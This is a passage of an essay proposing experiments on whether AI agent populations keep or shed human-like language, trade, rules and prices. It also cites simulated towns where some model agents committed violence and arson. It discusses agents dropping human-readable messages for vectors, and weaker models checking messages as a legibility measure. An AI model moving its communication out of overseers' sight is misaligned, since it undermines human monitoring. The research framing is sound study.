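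Trade in this test would still be only weak evidence against the shedding view, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that separate agents would trade if they had no better option. The experimenter should therefore add runs in which two agents can permanently pool their rewards, a crude form of merging. The functional view would be hard to defend if useful trade died out in most runs even after the experimenter had planted it. The shedding view would be hard to defend if agents usually invented trade and kept it even though pooling would have earned them as much reward.

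A feature can also come back because of how the learner is built. *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages* describes zebra finches that grew up in isolation and sang oddly. Young finches that learned from them changed the song back towards the normal one. They evidently lean towards the normal song, whether or not it works better. Researchers would have to repeat the fruit market with several agent designs to rule out such leanings as the cause.

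### Test two: stop rewarding readability

Messages between agents are a better test of whether AIs need language than private reasoning is, because somebody has to understand them.

An experiment could have one agent see the stock in a simulated warehouse and another order supplies. Training would reward both for correct orders and lower the reward for every symbol they send. Half the groups would also get a reward for messages that people can read. Independently of that split, half the groups would be copies of one model and half would combine several unrelated models. Every agent could send either symbols or vectors.

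The experimenter would also replace a tenth of the agents at regular intervals with newcomers, which would have to learn the code from a limited sample. This adapts the transmission chain, in which each learner learns from the one before. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced transmission chains to study how memories change in retelling. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have since used them to study languages, colour names and music.

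*Searching for Structure* (2024) ran six chains of eight generations, in which language models learned part of an invented language and passed it on. The first generation began with random words for shapes that varied in colour and number. In one of the resulting languages, words for two objects ended in "pepi" and words for three ended in "pitite".

Varying the starting language is the main control. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that chains of idealised learners converge on their prior assumptions, wherever they start. Some warehouse groups should therefore start with English, some with scrambled English and some with a random code. If all three starts lead to similar codes, the learners and the task explain the result. If only the English groups end up near English, they have kept what they inherited. Some groups should contain agents that never learned from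 text, because language models are biased towards human languages whatever code they start with.

According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), some researchers measure readability by whether a person can follow the text, and others by whether a weaker model can use it to catch bad answers. The paper also warns that text can make sense from line to line and still skip steps a weaker reader needs. So the experimenter should give a weaker, unrelated model only the messages and see whether it can fill the order. A second measure could be the chance that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene, which Toquebiau and colleagues calculated.

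If mixed groups gave up any code that newcomers could learn and still filled orders just as well, the functional view would be wrong about language. If they kept such a code even though they could use vectors and weren't rewarded for readability, the shedding view would be wrong about at least language. If copies switched to vectors, that wouldn't favor either view, since both predict it.

Researchers could use the same groups to test whether jokes and decoration are useful, by making them use up energy or by hiding them. In TerraLingua, agents start with 50 units of energy and can leave notes for others to read. One version deducts 10 units per note, and another hides every note from all the agents. Deducting energy for each joke would show how much agents give up to keep joking. If groups filled fewer orders when jokes were hidden, the jokes had been helping them. If hiding the jokes made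 no difference and the agents kept joking, joking was probably an inherited habit.

### Test three: vary how different the agents are

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) has already compared uniform and mixed populations by running five simulated towns, each with ten language-model agents, for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture.

All ten agents in the Claude town survived. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and committed no crimes. The Grok town died out within four days amid violence and arson, and the GPT-5-mini town died out without casting a vote. All the Gemini agents survived, although crimes accumulated throughout. The mixed town had the most votes and three survivors.

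These results can't show whether diversity creates a need for rules. The towns began with a constitution, a town hall and a voting procedure, so the agents didn't have to invent any of them. The single-model towns also differed so much from one another that nobody could tell what mixing models added. Agents that ran on the same model still had separate energy supplies, so they had different interests despite their shared design.

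A better experiment would separately vary whether agents share goals, whether they share a design, and whether they can inspect one another, which gives eight kinds of population. Each model should appear equally often in uniform and mixed populations. The agents could carry goods, hand them over, seize them and write notes, but would get no rules, prices or town hall. The inspection set-up could come from *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), where language models write programs that receive each other's code before acting.

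Agents would count as having prices if pairs of them that had never met exchanged the same goods at similar rates, and those rates changed when one of the goods became scarce. They would count as having rules if uninvolved agents punished or shunned a violator, and kept doing so after the agents that started the practice had gone. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) suggests another measure, which is whether agents choose enforcement when they could avoid it. In each round, its agents choose between a group that can punish its members and one that can't.

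Good results can come from a market's rules rather than the agents' trading skill. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated traders with no memory or strategy, limited only by a budget, did as well as experienced people in an auction. The auction's rules mostly explained their results. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) argues that outcomes among language-model agents also depend on the exchange rules that researchers give them. A test of the two views therefore needs runs with random traders and runs without trade. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated job market for AI agents, includes a version of the no-trade run in which every agent does its own tasks.

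An institution that looks familiar may not do the job it does among people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents decided how much of 20 tokens to put in a shared pot. Letting players punish one another sustains contributions among people, but it slightly reduced them among these agents. Agents can also settle on rules that serve no purpose, as many did in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. So once rules or prices appear, the experimenter should block them for a while and measure what the population loses.

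Two papers already provide some evidence about diversity. In the simulated financial market of *Emergence from Emergence* (2025), total welfare fell substantially when researchers gave every trader the average attitude to risk or the average patience. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that whether price bubbles formed was nearly always the same from run to run in markets run on one language model but varied in markets that mixed models, so experiments with mixed populations need more runs.

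Ten runs of each kind might be enough if the two views predict very different results. Suppose each run has a 0.8 chance of producing prices under the functional view and a 0.1 chance under the shedding view. The probability that at least five of ten runs produce prices is then above 99% under the functional view and below 0.2% under the shedding view. But if the chance per run under the shedding view were 0.6, at least five successes would be likely under that view too, with a probability of 83%.

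The functional view would fail if agents with conflicting goals and no inspection usually didn't develop rules or prices, or did just as well when the experimenter blocked those rules or prices. The shedding view would fail if rules and prices were as common and as useful with full inspection as without it.

### Telling usefulness from luck

Useless habits can last a long time by chance. Suppose 500 of 1,000 AIs tell jokes, joking has no effect on copying, and each new generation is made by copying AIs picked at random. The chance that two randomly chosen AIs differ in whether they joke falls by an average of 0.1% a generation. After 500 generations it would still average 61% of its starting value, so finding AIs that joke at that point would be no evidence that joking helps AIs get copied.

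Researchers in artificial evolution control for this with a neutral shadow. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes this as a second population, run alongside the real one, with the same gains and losses assigned to species at random. In one comparison, judged against the shadow, a species' success was probably due to adaptation only above a threshold of 50 individuals, whereas other studies had used an arbitrary threshold of 10. All three tests could use such a shadow for any surviving feature.

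### What present tests can't reach

Experiments cannot follow capable agents over very long periods. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* followed self-copying programs for thousands of generations in a system called Avida, but those programs were tiny. A habit that reduced copying by one part in 100,000 would take about 500,000 generations to fall from half of a population to 0.7%. In a population of 1,000, chance would outweigh such a small effect, so a test could make the habit look harmless even if selection would eventually remove it from a much larger population.

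Evolution might also produce institutions nobody has thought of. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) judged that artificial-life models were much less able than biology to keep producing new things. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) adds that the standard measures count new activity without showing whether it builds on what came before. That matters for law and markets, which people developed in many steps.

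The shedding view is harder to test because it is mainly about far more capable minds, which could redesign themselves to be easy to check, or merge safely. Simple programs can already read one another perfectly, but they are a weak test because they have little to hide and few disputes. If today's language models relied on rules, that might be because they are bad at inspecting one another. Researchers could check whether stronger models rely on rules less than weaker ones do, but a trend across existing models might not continue.

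Researchers could easily simulate a world without human customers by lowering their share from 100% to zero in steps and seeing which features fade. Creating such a world would be much harder, because people would still choose the tasks, pay for the computers and decide when to stop. Agents that have learned nothing from people are also still too simple to run anything like a court, and the agents that could run one have all learned about courts from human writing.
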